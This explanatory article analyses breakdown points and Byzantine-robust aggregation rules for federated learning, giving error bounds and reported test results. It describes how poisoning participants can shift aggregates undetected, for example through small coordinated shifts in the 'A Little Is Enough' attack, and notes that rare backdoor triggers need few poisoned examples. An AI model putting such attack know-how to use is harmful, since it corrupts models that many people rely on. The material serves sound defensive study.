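A single Byzantine participant can ruin a mean, no matter how many participants are honest, but ruining a median takes half of all participants. Statisticians call the share needed to ruin a method its breakdown point. A method that relies only on the participants' reports cannot have a useful breakdown point above one half. When the attacker controls less than half of the participants, the median's error is bounded, but the bound is above zero and grows with the attacker's share.

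### The breakdown point

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 thesis, and David Donoho and Peter Huber adapted it to finite datasets in 1983. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) gives the finite version as k/n, where n is the number of values in the dataset and k is the smallest number of values an attacker must change to be able to move the estimate arbitrarily far.

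For the mean, k is 1, because a single false value can move it any distance. So its breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches zero as the dataset grows.

For the median, k is (n + 1)/2, rounded down. As with the ten thermometers, the median stays within the range of the honest values until the attacker controls at least half of all the values. The breakdown point is therefore 5/10 for ten values and 51/101 for 101.

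An attacker who adds values instead of changing them faces almost the same limits. For n honest values, *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) gives a breakdown point of 1/(n + 1) for the mean and exactly 1/2 for the median, because the attacker has to add n values to break the median.

Even when an estimator has a high breakdown point, its error can become large before the attacker reaches it. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, gives the rule of thumb that the error grows roughly in proportion to the corrupted fraction up to a quarter of the breakdown point, and that this approximation remains usable somewhat beyond half of it. The median, which has a breakdown point of 50%, fits this rule when an attacker replaces normally distributed values. If the attacker replaces 10% of the values, the median shifts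 by 0.25 standard deviations, as proportional growth predicts. At 25% the shift is 0.67, close to the predicted 0.63, but at 45% it is 1.64, well above the predicted 1.13. A defender who relies on the median should therefore want the attacker's share to be well below one half.

### Why one half is the limit

Imagine that a server receives 100 reports of some quantity, 50 of them near 0 and 50 near 100, and that the attacker may control half of the participants. Either the true value is about 0 and the attacker sent the high reports, or it is about 100 and the attacker sent the low ones. The server cannot give an answer that is close to the truth in both cases. This conclusion rests on four premises:

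1. The server sees the reports but not which participants are honest.
2. The attacker can make its reports look just like those of honest participants measuring a different value.
3. The server must give a single answer.
4. The server knows nothing else that favors one value over the other.

Under the first two premises, the server receives the same 100 reports in both cases, so it must treat both cases alike. The fourth premise leaves it no reason to prefer either. Any answer it gives is at least 50 away from either 0 or 100. Choosing between 0 and 100 by coin flip doesn't help, because the server would then be wrong by 100 half the time. The attacker could have placed its reports near a million instead, or even further away, so the possible error has no limit.

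Davies and Gather prove that an attacker who can change half of the data can move the estimate arbitrarily far. Their proof covers every estimator that rises by L when every value rises by L. It compares two attacks on the same honest dataset, one that raises half of the values by L and one that lowers the other half by L. The two corrupted datasets are identical except that every value in the first is L higher, so their estimates differ by exactly L. At least one of those estimates must therefore be at least L/2 from the honest estimate, and L can be as large as the attacker chooses.

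Suppose a server receives 100 reports, one from each participant, with 51 near 0 and 49 near 100. If the server can assume that the attacker controls at most 49 participants, then only the high reports can all be false, because faking all the low ones would take 51 participants. The reports themselves don't rule out an attacker with 51 participants, so the server has to get the bound from somewhere else.

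The same limit applies to classification. Kearns and Li point out in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that no algorithm can learn at an error rate of one half, because the labels are then essentially fair coin flips.

The limit is lower for some kinds of method. When data has several dimensions, an estimate may also have to rotate and stretch with the data. Hampel describes a 1976 result by Ricardo Maronna showing that well-behaved estimators that meet this requirement have a breakdown point of at most one divided by the number of dimensions, or 1% in 100 dimensions. Statisticians later found estimators that meet the requirement and still reach 50%, but Hampel calls them "pathological" and considers it more reasonable to drop the requirement.

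### Unavoidable error below one half

An attacker with a smaller share can still imitate honest data with a slightly different mean. Suppose a server must estimate the mean of 90 honest reports after an attacker has added 10 false ones. It receives 80 reports of 0, 10 of −9 and 10 of +9. If the reports of +9 are false, the honest mean is −1, and if the reports of −9 are false, it is +1. The server cannot distinguish these cases, so any estimate it gives will be wrong by at least 1 in one of them.

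The honest reports have a standard deviation of 2.83 in both cases, so the unavoidable error is 0.35 standard deviations. For a corrupted fraction ε, the same construction gives an error of √(ε/(1 − 2ε)) standard deviations, which is close to √ε when ε is small. When ε is 1%, the error is 0.10 standard deviations.

If the server did not know a limit on the honest standard deviation, the attacker could use 9 million instead of 9, and the error would be a million times larger. Diakonikolas and Kane note that, in general, estimating a mean under attack is impossible without some assumption about the honest data. A guarantee therefore needs a bound on how widely honest values can vary as well as a bound on the attacker.

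An attacker can do less damage when the data are normally distributed, because rare extreme values have little effect on the mean of such data. But the attacker can still make one population look like another. Suppose the honest data come from one of two normal populations, both with a standard deviation of 1, whose means are −0.14 and +0.14. Of 90 typical values from each, about 80 match. The other ten are low values in the first population and high values in the second. The attacker adds the ten values found only in the population that the honest data did not come from. The server sees the same mixture in both cases, so it may be wrong by 0.14.

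To find the error for other fractions, let the two means be δ apart and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The two curves differ on a share 2Φ(δ/2) − 1 of the honest data, and the attacker can cover this difference if (1 − ε)(2Φ(δ/2) − 1) = ε. The unavoidable error is then δ/2, where Φ(δ/2) = 0.5/(1 − ε). For small ε, it is about 1.25ε.

| Corrupted fraction, attacker adds | Unavoidable error, normal data | Unavoidable error, only the standard deviation known |
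|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| 50% | Unlimited | Unlimited |

*Errors are in standard deviations of the honest data.*

More data would not reduce these errors, because the number of poisoned examples grows with the dataset and the two explanations remain indistinguishable even with infinitely many examples. The errors for normal data equal the farthest that an attacker who adds values can shift the median. So with a large dataset, no other method can guarantee a smaller error than the median for one-dimensional normal data.

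Diakonikolas and Kane report that methods can reach both kinds of limit up to constant factors, but this is harder when the data has many dimensions. Taking the median of each coordinate can give an error on the order of ε√d in d dimensions, which is 100 times the unavoidable error when d is 10,000. A method that John Tukey proposed in 1975 keeps the error from growing with the dimension, but it is infeasible to compute in general. The first efficient methods to do this appeared in 2016.

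The constant factors can also be large. In *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ0 Minimization*, Liu, Deshmukh and Veeravalli (2020) prove an error bound of about 11 × √ε standard deviations for a corrupted fraction ε of up to 33%. At 10% the bound is 3.6 standard deviations, ten times the unavoidable error in the table. The proof requires about 40 billion examples if the data have 100 dimensions. These figures are for the worst case. Practical versions of the method did well in the paper's experiments, but only the bounds hold against every attack within the budget.

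### Why the data cannot supply the bound

If the attacker may add values of any kind, a defender cannot measure the corrupted fraction ε from the data and so has to assume it. As Luo and Gao (2024) explain in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, the same dataset can be a mixture of honest and false values in many different proportions.

Judging how accurate a median is requires a bound ε on the fraction of corrupted values, even though computing the median does not. For a large sample of normal data with a standard deviation of 1, Luo and Gao give a 95% interval of 2.57 × (1.36/√n + ε) on either side of the median. For the same 10,000 values and the same median, the interval is ±0.06 if we assume at most 1% are corrupted and ±0.16 if we assume at most 5% are.

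Luo and Gao also construct an interval that adapts to an unknown ε, and they prove that no adaptive interval can shrink much faster. Ignoring constants, the length of their interval is 1/√(ln n) + 1/√(ln(1/ε)). Even if all the data are clean, the length falls only as 1/√(ln n), compared with 1/√n for someone who knows that they are clean. Halving an ordinary interval takes four times as much data, while halving the adaptive one takes n⁴ values instead of n, so a defender who starts with a million values needs 10²⁴.

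An attacker can make normally distributed data with one mean look almost exactly like clean normally distributed data with a different mean. Only the most extreme values reveal the attack, and even a very large sample contains few of them.

*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds the same penalty in many dimensions, along with a computational one. For a broad class of algorithms, shrinking the region that should contain the mean to a width of about 1/√m requires data or computation that grows roughly like d, the number of dimensions, raised to a power proportional to m, so halving the width quadruples the exponent.

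Both constructions still need a bound. The main results in both papers cap the corrupted fraction, ε, at 5%, and they guarantee that the interval contains the true mean only when the attacker stays within that cap. The interval adapts to the value of ε within that range, but the defender still has to justify the 5% cap.

### The accuracy limit for classifiers

Kearns and Li proved a similar limit for learning to classify. A learner can guarantee an error below τ only if the malicious noise rate is below τ/(1 + τ). Under malicious noise, the attacker controls examples selected at random.

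A spam filter shows where this formula comes from. The developer doesn't know in advance whether newsletters count as spam. Of 1,000 honest training emails, 100 are newsletters, all labeled as spam. An attacker adds 100 newsletters labeled as legitimate, so the filter learns from 100 newsletters with each label. It would have received the same training set if newsletters were legitimate and the attacker had added the ones labeled as spam. Whichever label the filter learns, it misclassifies every newsletter, or 10% of honest mail, in one of the two cases. The attacker needed 100 of the 1,100 training emails, or 9.1%.

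An attacker can choose a kind of input that makes up a share τ of the honest data and add one contradictory example for each honest example of that kind. If there are n honest examples in total, the attacker adds τn false ones, so its share of the combined dataset is τ/(1 + τ).

| Error the developer wants to stay below | Malicious noise that makes this impossible |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% |
| 5% | 4.8% |
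| 10% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 16.7% |

The limit applies to learners that must work for any mix of inputs and assign one fixed label to each input. A filter that labeled newsletters at random would be wrong about half of them in either case, which lowers the unavoidable error only to 5%. Blanc and colleagues describe the noise rate as essentially a lower bound on any learner's error in several models of adversarial noise.

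Collecting more data does not change the limit, and a learner close to it needs a great deal of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to τ/Δ² + D/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the noise rate and the limit, and D measures how complex the possible classifiers are. For a target error of 10%, raising the noise rate from 5% to 9% makes Δ 45 times smaller, so the first term grows about 2,000-fold and the second 45-fold.

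Kearns and Li's definition gives the learner an upper bound on the noise rate, because they do not expect anyone to know the exact rate. They add that the learner can usually do without this bound. But a developer who promises an error below 1% is assuming that less than 1% of the data is malicious, whether or not the algorithm takes a bound as input.

The newsletter example also suggests why targeted attacks can succeed with so little poisoned data. The attacker had to match the number of honest newsletters, so targeting a rarer kind of email would have required fewer false examples. If a backdoor trigger never appears in honest data, the attacker has no honest examples to match, so this argument gives no minimum number of poisoned examples.

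### One third when participants must agree among themselves

A trusted server receives one version of each participant's report. Without such a server, participants must exchange messages with each other, and a malicious participant can send different versions to different recipients. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, show that this lowers the tolerable share of malicious participants from just under one half to just under one third. If f participants are malicious, agreement requires at least 3f + 1 participants.

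In their version, a commander sends an order to lieutenants, and any of these generals may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow his. The generals send what the paper calls oral messages, whose content the sender fully controls, so a lieutenant can misreport an order when passing it on.

Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if even one of them is a traitor. In one scenario, a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, because his commander is loyal. In another scenario, the commander is the traitor and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. Both lieutenants truthfully report what they heard. The first has received the same messages as before, so he must attack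 again. By the same reasoning, the second must obey the order to retreat, so one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

This result extends to larger groups. If some method could handle f traitors among 3f generals, each of three generals could play the parts of f generals. A single traitor among the three would then account for at most f traitors in the larger group, so the three generals would reach agreement, which is impossible. The requirement is the same if the generals only need to agree approximately, such as by attacking within ten minutes of each other.

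A fourth general is enough to handle one traitor. The lieutenants tell each other what order they received, and each follows the majority of the three versions he has. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, the other two each have two correct versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three versions, so they reach the same decision. For larger groups, the paper's method repeats this exchange in several rounds, and the number of messages grows from 9 for one traitor among four generals to 3,609 for three among ten.

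Signed messages that nobody can forge remove the one-third limit. A lieutenant can claim that the commander ordered a retreat only if he can show the signed order. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can show them to each other, see that he is a traitor and fall back on a rule they agreed on beforehand. Lamport and colleagues state that the problem is then solvable for any number of generals and traitors.

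A signature proves who sent a message but not that its content is true. In the example with 50 reports near 0 and 50 near 100, every participant could sign its report and everyone could agree on which 100 reports had arrived, but they still would not know which 50 to believe. Signatures therefore solve the problem of agreeing on the reports, but the one-half limit on learning from them remains. In federated learning with one trusted server, all updates go to the same place, so the one-third limit does not apply to combining them.

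### Relaxing the premises

The one-half argument fails if any of its premises is false. Some defenses drop one of these premises and rely on another assumption instead.

A defense may rely on the attacker being unable to imitate honest data. Davies and Gather describe a dataset in which 99% of the values are noise and the rest lie very close to a straight line. It may be possible to find the line, because random values are very unlikely to line up by chance. But an attacker who knows what the defender is looking for can put its own values on a different line. This approach therefore requires a limit on what the attacker knows or can produce, which threat models don't provide if they assume the attacker has full knowledge of the data and the defense.

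The defender may also know the range of possible answers in advance, which Davies and Gather note is enough for a breakdown point of 1. For example, if a room is known to be between 15 and 25 degrees, a server that never answers outside that range is never wrong by more than 10 degrees, even if every thermometer is malicious. But ignoring the thermometers and always answering 20 would guarantee an error of at most 5 degrees. A breakdown point of 1 means only that the error has some limit, which may be too large to be useful.

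#### Several answers instead of one

In list-decodable learning, the algorithm returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate. If 50 reports are near 0 and 50 are near 100, the list would be 0 and 100. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gave efficient methods of this kind for a wide range of learning problems, including some in which most of the data is malicious.

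Their methods exploit a dilemma for the attacker. False data that resemble the honest data can shift the answer only slightly, while very different false data form separate groups. The algorithm can give each large group its own answer instead of deciding which group is honest.

The size of the list depends on the honest fraction, α. If α is 10%, an attacker with the other 90% can create nine false groups that look just as plausible as the honest one, so the list may need ten answers. The error also grows as α shrinks. For a mean, it is on the order of 1/√α standard deviations, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 3.2 when α is 10%. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) identifies low accuracy as a fundamental limitation of the earlier proofs and studies how much accuracy is possible.

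List-decodable learning replaces the assumption that the attacker controls less than half the data with the assumption that at least a fraction α is honest. If the defender assumes 10% is honest and the true figure is 5%, the honest group may be too small for its model to appear on the list of candidates. The defender also still has to choose from that list, and a list of ten is of little use to a developer who has to release one model when nine may be the attacker's.

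#### A small set of trusted data

The learner can use trusted data to make that choice. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning. The learner has a large untrusted dataset, of which at least a fraction α is honest, and a small set of verified examples. In the example with two groups of 50, a single verified report near 0 would be enough. In general, the number of verified examples needed to choose from a list grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of 1,000 candidates requires about three times as many as a list of ten.

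The two approaches are closely related, because a learner that needs k verified examples can instead draw many random groups of k from the untrusted data and compute an answer from each group as if it were verified. A group is entirely honest with probability about αᵏ, so roughly (1/α)ᵏ groups are likely to include an honest one. With α at 10% and k at 3, this produces a list of about 1,000 candidate answers, which three verified examples would make unnecessary.

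A developer with a small verified dataset could train on it alone and ignore the rest, but a few examples are rarely enough for data with many dimensions. The average of k verified examples in d dimensions has an error of about √(d/k) standard deviations, or 10 for 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions. Using the untrusted data to produce candidate answers can reduce this error, because the developer then needs the verified examples only to choose among the candidates. However, *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* notes that when the candidates are inaccurate, the chosen answer is inaccurate too.

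In federated learning, a server with a small clean dataset could compute its own update and give less weight to participants' updates that point in a very different direction. This works only if the clean data resemble what honest participants hold. If the server's data cover only some of the participants' languages or habits, it may discount honest updates from participants whose languages or habits are missing.

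Semi-verified learning needs two bounds. First, at least a fraction α of the large dataset must be honest, because otherwise it may contain nothing worth learning. Second, Charikar and colleagues assume that every verified example comes from the honest distribution. This second bound allows no corruption at all, but a developer can check 20 examples far more carefully than a billion. The developer must also protect those 20 examples very well. If a majority vote over them decides between two candidate models, an attacker who corrupts ten can force a tie.

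## How many malicious participants aggregation rules tolerate

A server that relies only on the updates it receives cannot tolerate a round in which half of the participants are malicious. Several common aggregation rules come within one or two participants of this limit. But a rule can produce a poor update even when the number of malicious participants is within its limit, and when honest participants hold different data, attackers can make training fail with far fewer than half of the participants.

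### Five rules

Suppose seven participants each send one number, and the server assumes at most one is malicious. The honest numbers are 1, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12, which have a mean of 6. The attacker sends 100, which raises the mean of all seven numbers to 19.4.

A real update is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter, and may contain millions of them. The coordinate-wise median takes the median for each parameter separately. The example has only one parameter, and its median is 6.

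The coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which Yin and colleagues analyzed along with the median, removes the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the remaining n − 2f. Here it removes 1 and 100 and gives 7. It discards an honest value because the server doesn't know in advance whether the attacker will push the average up or down.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. With one parameter it equals the ordinary median, but with several it can be very different from the coordinate-wise median. If three participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which discards all three contributions. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean.

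*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) introduced Krum, which selects a single update. For each update, the server finds the n − f − 2 others closest to it and adds up the squared distances to them. It outputs the update with the smallest total. In the example, each number has four such neighbors. The total for 5 is 1 + 1 + 9 + 16 = 27, the lowest, so Krum outputs 5. The total for 100 is over 34,000.

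Krum requires n ≥ 2f + 3, where n is the number of participants and f is the maximum number that are malicious. It selects the update with the lowest total squared distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors. A malicious update can have at most f − 1 malicious neighbors, so the requirement ensures that at least two of the neighbors counted in its total are honest. A malicious update can therefore get a low total only if it is close to some honest updates.

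An update can be close to the others overall and still have an extreme value in one parameter. If honest updates have a million parameters and typically differ by 1 in each, they are about 1,000 apart. Changing one parameter of an honest update by another 100 raises that distance only to about 1,005, so Krum may well select the altered update. Bulyan addresses this in two steps. The server first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to pick n − 2f updates. For each parameter, it then averages the n − 4f picked values closest to their median, which excludes a lone extreme value.

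Bulyan's extra protection roughly halves the fraction of malicious participants it can tolerate. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives Bulyan's condition as n ≥ 4f + 3, where f of the n participants are malicious, which leaves at least three values to average.

| Rule | Condition | Most malicious participants among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | f < n/2 | 49 |
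| Geometric median | f < n/2 | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | f < n/2 | 49 |
| Krum | n ≥ 2f + 3 | 48 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 24 |

These limits apply to the participants in a single round, not to everyone registered. The last three rules also require an assumed value of f as input.

### How large the error can be

With 49 malicious participants among 100, the median still lies within the range of the honest values, but it may lie at the very edge of that range. To compare rules, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, defined a measure called (f, κ)-robustness. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, whichever f participants are malicious and whatever they send,

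(distance from the output to the honest mean)² ≤ κ × (variance of the honest updates).

The variance is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. If κ is 4, the output can be up to two standard deviations from that mean.

For example, suppose 49 honest participants send 0 and 41 send 1. Ten malicious participants also send 1, so 51 of the 100 values are 1 and the median is 1. The honest mean is 0.456, its squared distance from the median is 0.296, and the honest variance is 0.248. The ratio of squared distance to variance is 1.2, so κ for the median must be at least 1.2 when f is 10. With 40 malicious participants, the median is 1 even if only 11 of the 60 honest participants send 1, and the ratio is then 4.5.

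This example gives a lower bound on κ. Allouah and colleagues proved upper bounds on κ for four rules. The upper bounds depend on r = f/(n − 2f), the number of malicious participants divided by the number by which honest participants outnumber them.

| Rule | Proven κ | f = 10 of 100 | f = 40 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 5.1 | 36 |
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.84 | 36 |
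| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 6.75 | 18 |
| Lower limit for any rule | r | 0.125 | 2 |

*The analysis uses a slight variant of Krum that works for any f below n/2.*

The lower limit is the square of the unavoidable error derived earlier for data with a known standard deviation. That error is 0.35 at 10% and 1.41 at 40%. Going from 10 to 40 malicious participants out of 100 multiplies the limit by 16, because the number of attackers quadruples and the honest participants' lead over them falls to a quarter, from 80 to 20.

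With 10% malicious participants, the trimmed mean has by far the best guarantee of the four, since it averages 80 of the 100 values for each parameter. At 40% it averages only 20. At f = 49 it averages the two middle values, so it is identical to the median. The formulas still give a κ of about 3,700 for the trimmed mean and 2,600 for the median, so at least the larger figure must be too high.

In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the smallest valid κ for a given rule. For Krum, their formulas place it between 1.2 and 6.6 at f = 10 and between 4.5 and 17.5 at f = 40. The lower bounds come from the same kind of near-even split as in the example above, where Krum also outputs the majority value. At f = 40, Krum and the median have the same lower bound of 4.5, and nobody has shown which is better in the worst case, although Krum looks twice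 as good in the table.

Engineers often prefer MultiKrum, which averages the m updates with the lowest totals instead of selecting one. With m = n − f, the smallest valid κ is between 0.5 and 2.6 at f = 10 and between 2 and 17.3 at f = 40, so averaging may help little against 40 attackers. Bareilles and colleagues call their result the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a related property for a slight variant.

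The bound on one update also leads to a bound on training, stated in terms of the gradient, which shows how the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) changes as each parameter changes. The gradient is zero where no small change to the model would help. Allouah and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, the server can find a model at which the squared gradient of the average honest loss is at most about 4κG², where G² is the most that the honest participants' gradients can vary at any model. For a given κ, the bound therefore allows more damage when the honest participants' gradients differ more. If all honest participants hold the same data and use all of it in every round, G is zero and the attackers cannot keep the gradient away from zero.

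### Mixing updates before combining them

When there are few attackers, most of these rules have a κ far above the best possible value. With one malicious participant among 100, the lower limit is 0.01, but Krum's κ is at least 0.98 because Krum discards 99 of the 100 updates. The median's κ is 0.96 even with no attackers, according to a formula cited in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025).

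Allouah and colleagues propose a preparatory step called nearest-neighbor mixing. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, counting the update itself, and then applies Krum, a median or another rule to these averages.

With n = 100 and f = 10, each average covers 90 updates, at least 80 of them honest. Any two averages share at least 80 updates, so they lie much closer together than the original updates did, and it matters far less which one Krum selects. The attacker's updates are also replaced by averages of mostly honest updates.

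If a rule has robustness κ, mixing changes κ to at most 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1). For Krum with one malicious participant among 100, the upper bound on κ improves from 6.06 to 0.57. Krum without mixing has a proven minimum κ of 0.98, so the improvement is not just the result of a loose bound. Chen, Zhang and Huang show that mixing followed by Krum has a κ of at most 56f/(n − 2f). κ therefore shrinks toward zero along with the attackers' share, but this bound is still 56 times the lower limit, whatever the number of attackers.

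At larger shares of malicious participants, the guarantee doesn't improve. For Krum, the bound rises from 6.75 to 6.9 at f = 10 and from 18 to 101 at f = 40. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for an improvement as f/n < κ/(8 + 9κ), where κ is the starting bound. The threshold is 9.8% for a κ of 6.75 and stays below one ninth for any κ.

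Mixing does much better in tests than this bound suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier with 17 participants, 4 of them malicious (24%), and gave each participant a very uneven mix of digits. Without attackers, the classifier reached 98.0% accuracy. The table shows each method's result under whichever of five attacks damaged it most.

| Rule | Worst accuracy alone | Worst accuracy with mixing |
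|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 75.3% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The reported figures are each method's best accuracy at any point during training, so they somewhat overstate how well every method performs. The trimmed mean's large gain is surprising because its κ already shrinks with the attacker's share, so there is no theoretical reason to add mixing. Allouah and colleagues suspect that analyzing typical cases instead of worst cases would explain the gain.

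Mixing also costs computing time, since 100 participants make 4,950 pairs to compare. Krum has to make the same comparisons anyway.

### When honest participants hold different data

Suppose a keyboard model learns from 100 phones, 20 of them malicious. Only 20 of the 80 honest phones belong to people who write in a certain dialect. For a parameter that matters only to this dialect, the dialect users' phones send +1, the other 60 honest phones send 0, and the malicious phones send −1.

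The server receives 20 updates of +1, 60 of 0 and 20 of −1. It cannot tell whether the +1 or the −1 updates are the honest ones. The attacker controls a fifth of all the phones but half of the 40 that send nonzero updates for this parameter, so the argument for the one-half limit applies to those 40 phones.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turned this problem into a general limit. They assume that at every model

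variance of the honest gradients ≤ G² + B² × (mean honest gradient)².

G² is the disagreement that may remain when the mean gradient is zero, and B measures how quickly the disagreement may grow with the mean gradient. There is a proof that no method can guarantee any accuracy once the malicious share reaches 1/(2 + B²). This limit is the familiar 50% when B is 0, and it falls to 33% at B = 1, 17% at B = 2 and 9% at B = 3.

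For the dialect parameter, the honest mean is 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875, which is three times the squared mean. With B² = 3, the limit is 1/5, the same as the attacker's share in the example.

The proof uses the same arrangement of three groups. Two groups of f participants have their lowest loss at very different models, and the loss of the remaining n − 2f participants barely depends on the model. Either group of f could be the malicious one. When the malicious share is at or above the limit, the two models can be arbitrarily far apart without violating the assumption about G and B, so the error has no bound.

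The formula can be derived from κ. The squared error of the aggregated update is at most κ times the honest variance. When the mean gradient is large, G² hardly matters, and the squared error is at most about κB² times the squared gradient. If κB² is below 1, the error is smaller than the gradient, so the server's step reduces the honest loss. Substituting the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), and rearranging gives f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

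Real rules have a larger κ, so their guarantees allow less disagreement. With 10 malicious participants among 100, an ideal rule would work for any B² below 8. With their proven κ, the trimmed mean is guaranteed to work only for B² below 1.2 and Krum only for B² below 0.15.

Even below the limit, some error is unavoidable, and it grows in proportion to f/(n − (2 + B²)f). If B² is 3 and there are 100 participants, increasing the number of malicious ones from 10 to 19 makes this minimum error 19 times as large.

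Allouah and colleagues tested whether such early failures happen by training a simple digit classifier with ten honest participants, each holding images of just one digit. They added between one and nine malicious participants, who sent updates pointing the wrong way. The server applied mixing and then Krum, the trimmed mean or one of the two medians. With all four rules, training failed to converge once the malicious share exceeded one quarter, which happened when the number of malicious participants rose from three (23% of the total) to four (29%).

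A limit of one quarter would correspond to a B² of 2. But the test doesn't show that every method would fail there, because combining mixing with these rules gives a larger κ than an ideal rule has.

A server also cannot easily calculate its own limit, because B depends on data that the server never sees. Even Allouah and colleagues used a rough approximation in their own experiments. An operator who knows that fewer than half of the participants are malicious may therefore not know whether training is safe.

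### Tests with increasingly different data

Wang and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 participants, keeping 6 of them (30%) malicious while varying the honest participants' data. They sorted part of the training data by digit before distributing it and spread the rest evenly, so a larger sorted share made the participants' data differ more. The table gives the accuracy under the worst of six attacks.

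| Rule | 50% sorted | 60% sorted | 70% sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 86.8% | 52.8% | 9.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 75.4% | 33.6% | 10.3% |
| Krum | 50.3% | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| Geometric median | 9.6% | 9.2% | 9.4% |
| Truncated quadratic | 93.4% | 92.5% | 92.1% |

The coordinate-wise median went from useful to useless with no additional attackers, so saying it "tolerates 30%" would be reasonable for the first column but false for the last. The geometric median failed throughout because of one attack that sent large false updates, but it did much better against the other five. The researchers computed it approximately, in ten steps, so its failure may not reflect how the exact rule performs.

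The last row shows the researchers' own method. The server starts from an estimate of the honest mean, ignores every update beyond a cutoff distance from it, moves the estimate toward the average of the remaining updates, and repeats. Because it ignores distant updates completely, an attacker gains nothing by making them more extreme.

The method's success is hard to predict from κ. Its proven κ is 1.0 when 10% of participants are malicious and 79 when 40% are, so at 40% its guarantee is worse than those of Krum and the trimmed mean. A related rule, which shrinks distant updates instead of ignoring them, has the same proven κ, but its worst accuracy was 9.8% in all three columns. The proof sets the cutoff using the true mean and variance of the honest participants' updates. A real server doesn't have these, so the researchers estimated them with medians. Other groups have not yet confirmed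 the method's advantage, and attacks designed against its cutoff would be a harder test.

Wang and colleagues also tested the older rules with bucketing, in which the server puts the updates into random groups and averages each group before applying a rule. This makes the averages of honest groups more alike, but one malicious member can spoil a group's average. With groups of two, attackers who make up 25% of the participants can spoil half of the groups if they all land in different ones. In the tests, rules with bucketing failed with more than 4 malicious participants out of 20, while the same rules without it handled at least 6.

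In a test against one attack, nearest-neighbor mixing kept accuracy high with up to 9 malicious participants out of 20 when half of the data was sorted. With 6 malicious participants and more than 80% of the data sorted, the rules failed despite mixing. Honest updates are then so far apart that an honest participant's nearest neighbors are more likely to include malicious ones.

### Shifts that look like honest variation

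All of these guarantees allow some error, and an attacker can choose its direction. In the "A Little Is Enough" attack, malicious participants agree on a shift small enough to pass for normal variation among honest updates, so a filter that looks for extreme values doesn't remove their updates.

A small shift matters because the attacker can repeat it. Ten malicious participants among 100 can move the median of normally distributed values by about 0.14 standard deviations. If they move it in the same direction for 1,000 rounds and nothing counteracts them, the total shift is about 140 standard deviations. The honest participants' random noise would add up to only about 4, because its direction varies from round to round.

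Honest gradients usually oppose the attackers' shift. If the shift makes the model worse on honest data, these gradients grow and push the model back, which is why the convergence theorems can bound the final error. But the more the honest gradients differ from one another, the larger both the bound and the shift that attackers can hide.

In the tests with 4 malicious participants out of 17, this attack reduced Krum to 10.2% accuracy, the median to 68.7% and the trimmed mean to 76.2%. The geometric median had 92.0% accuracy under this attack but 57.9% under a different one.

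One defense is to reduce the variation among honest updates, which hides the attack. Each honest participant can send momentum, a running average of its recent gradients, which smooths out the noise from using a small random batch of data each time. This works well when that noise is the main reason honest updates differ. *Robust Distributed Learning* points out that momentum does little when the updates differ because participants hold different data, since averaging over time doesn't remove those differences. The tests with 17 participants already used momentum.

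Mixing, another defense, raised accuracy to 78.3% with Krum, 80.5% with the median and 79.0% with the trimmed mean, but lowered it to 81.3% with the geometric median. All four results were still 17 to 20 percentage points below the 98.0% reached without an attack.

The damage was smaller when honest participants had more in common. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the same attack with 30% malicious participants left every rule with an accuracy between 92% and 96% when half of the data was sorted, and between 89% and 95% when 70% was sorted. The two sets of tests differ in other ways too, so they don't isolate the effect of the data.

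### Backdoors

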